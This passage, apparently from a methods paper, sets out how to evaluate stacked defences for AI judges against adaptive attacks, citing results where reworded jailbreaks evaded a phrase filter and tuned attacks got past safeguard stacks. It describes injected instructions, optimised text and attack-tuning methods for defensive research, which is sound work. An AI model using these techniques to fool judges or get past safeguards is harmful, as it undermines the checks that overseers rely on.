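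The attack experiment needs about 21,000 calls per judge, 20 for each of 1,050 inputs. Soumik paid about $0.001 per evaluation for his stack with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, and each evaluation took two calls. At those prices, it would cost roughly $11 with Flash and $160 with Claude. Collecting a thousand independent questions with reliable labels would probably take more effort than judging them.

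### A fixed attack set and a tuned one

The attacks should include injected instructions, answers with no content, padding and style, optimised text, and solutions that reach the right result through faulty working. The evaluator should withhold at least one of these families until every choice about the defences is final. Maiorano recorded a digital fingerprint of his attack set before his first measurement, so that anyone could later check that he hadn't changed it to suit the results.

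He then had a language model reword a larger set of attacks. After the rewording, the phrase filter blocked 5% of jailbreaks, which try to talk a model out of its rules, down from 20%. Rewording is an easy way to produce another test set, though rewordings of one attack are not a new family of attacks. All versions of the same attack, and all attacks on the same question, belong together in either the tuning set or the test set.

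Every condition should face the same fixed set of attacks, because the factorial model compares results on shared inputs. Each of the eight conditions should also face a set tuned against it. Alotaibi and Ahmed show that neither result can replace the other, and that combining the results of attacks tuned to separate safeguards doesn't work either. They attacked six safeguards one at a time and counted the harmful requests that got past all six, which gave a predicted success rate of 47% against the full stack. When they attacked the stack directly, the rate was 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so the stack improved on it by less than half as much as predicted. Four pairs of safeguards, attacked in the same way, did no better than the stronger safeguard in each pair.

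The tuned attacks need equal search budgets, or a defence can appear to help the attacker. For each defended version, Alotaibi and Ahmed started from the attacks already found against the undefended model and searched further. On the chat model that refused more readily, attacks succeeded 15% of the time without defences and 50% of the time against a safeguard that takes a vote over altered copies of the request. When they ran the attacks tuned against the safeguard on the undefended model, 42% succeeded, so most of the apparent harm came from better attacks.

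A judge experiment can guard against this by running each of the eight sets of tuned attacks on all eight conditions. If the attacks tuned on the full stack beat the undefended judge more often than the attacks tuned on that judge do, the search against the undefended judge stopped too early.

An equal budget could mean an equal number of judge calls or an equal number of submitted answers. With equal calls, an attacker facing a five-vote judge can try only a fifth as many answers as one facing a single-vote judge, which makes voting look stronger. Someone who submits answers to a leaderboard doesn't pay for the evaluator's calls, so counting submissions is more realistic there. During training, the same organisation pays for both the answers and the judge calls, so the choice is less clear.

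Even with an equal count, one search method applied eight times may suit some conditions much better than others. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their thirteen cases that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. Alotaibi and Ahmed's strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks from one search method and 19% from another that tried about a thirtieth as many candidates. An evaluator should use at least two methods that work differently, and publish the judge set-ups so that others can try their own attacks.

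The experiment also needs to report results separately for each judge. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) replayed 149 fixed attack sessions against four models that acted as operators of a simulated nuclear plant. The overall success rates were similar, between 8.7% and 12.1%, but the same guardrails lowered the rate for one model and raised it for another. They also warn that they developed some of the attacks against one model, which may bias the set toward that model's weaknesses.

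For each condition, the evaluator should report the success rate for each family, the average over families and the rate for the worst family. The highest of several measured rates tends to be too high. If six families each have a true success rate of 20% and the evaluator tests each on 100 inputs, the highest measured rate will average about 25%. Retesting the worst family on new inputs removes this bias. Similarly, the lowest measured rate tends to be too low when the evaluator compares defences, so the evaluator should pick the best stack and the best single defence on one split and report results for both on another.

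### Accuracy, rejected answers and cost

In all eight conditions, the judge should also assess ordinary answers, both right and wrong, to measure clean accuracy and the share of good answers it rejects. That share has to be measured on the full stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless requests, the safeguards refused 60 requests between them, but the full stack refused 83. No safeguard had refused the extra 23 by itself.

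Attack success rates aren't directly comparable between conditions that reject different shares of good answers, since almost any judge can resist more attacks by becoming stricter. In the invented table, attacks succeed 16% of the time against all three defences together and 25% of the time against truncation with reasoning. Suppose the three together reject 12% of good answers and the pair rejects 5%. If the evaluator makes the pair stricter until it also rejects 12%, and its attack success rate falls to 15%, then the votes have added computation without adding protection.

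Such adjustments require a judge that returns more than yes or no, such as a score or a probability of yes. With five votes, the evaluator can change how many must be yes, and can choose randomly between two neighbouring thresholds to reach a rate between theirs. The good answers used to set the threshold should come from the same source as those in the test. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one safeguard to block about 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their benchmark.

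Comparisons should also use the same number of judge calls. In the invented table, the full stack lowers attack success by 24 points more than reasoning alone, but the stack makes five calls and reasoning makes one. When both sides make five calls, adding truncation to the combination of reasoning and voting lowers attack success from 34% to 16%. Adding voting to truncation and reasoning lowers it from 25% to 16%, but this 9-point gain requires four extra calls. The evaluator should then consider how else those four calls could be used, for instance on the check against a false reference that Liu and colleagues designed.

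Calls are only a rough measure of cost. A reasoned verdict can use hundreds of tokens where a direct one uses a few, and truncation shortens the judge's input. The price per call also differs between judges. In Soumik's study, Flash slightly outperformed Claude when both used the stack, and it cost about a fifteenth as much. A paper that recommends a stack for an expensive judge should therefore compare that setup with a cheaper judge at the same total cost.

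### What a paper must report

Maloyan describes robustness as relative to a fixed family of attacks and a fixed evaluation protocol, and the same qualification applies to every claim about a stack. Any such claim should come with:

- the attack success rate for each condition, the number of independent questions, and the individual verdicts
- the judge's exact version, the prompts, the temperature, the cut-off length and the number of votes
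- clean accuracy, the share of good answers rejected, and the calls and tokens used
- results by attack family, on average and at worst, with the held-out families marked and the search budget stated for tuned attacks

The three claims then need different evidence:

- "Additive" requires a named scale, a tolerance chosen in advance, and an interval for the interaction that lies wholly inside it.
- "Synergistic" requires a named scale, every combination of the defences involved, and an interval that excludes zero in the favourable direction. The paper should also give the result on the other scales.
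- "Better than its best member" requires a direct comparison on the same inputs, with equal rejection of good answers and an equal number of calls. The evaluator must have chosen both the stack and the member on other data, and must have tuned attacks against each of them.
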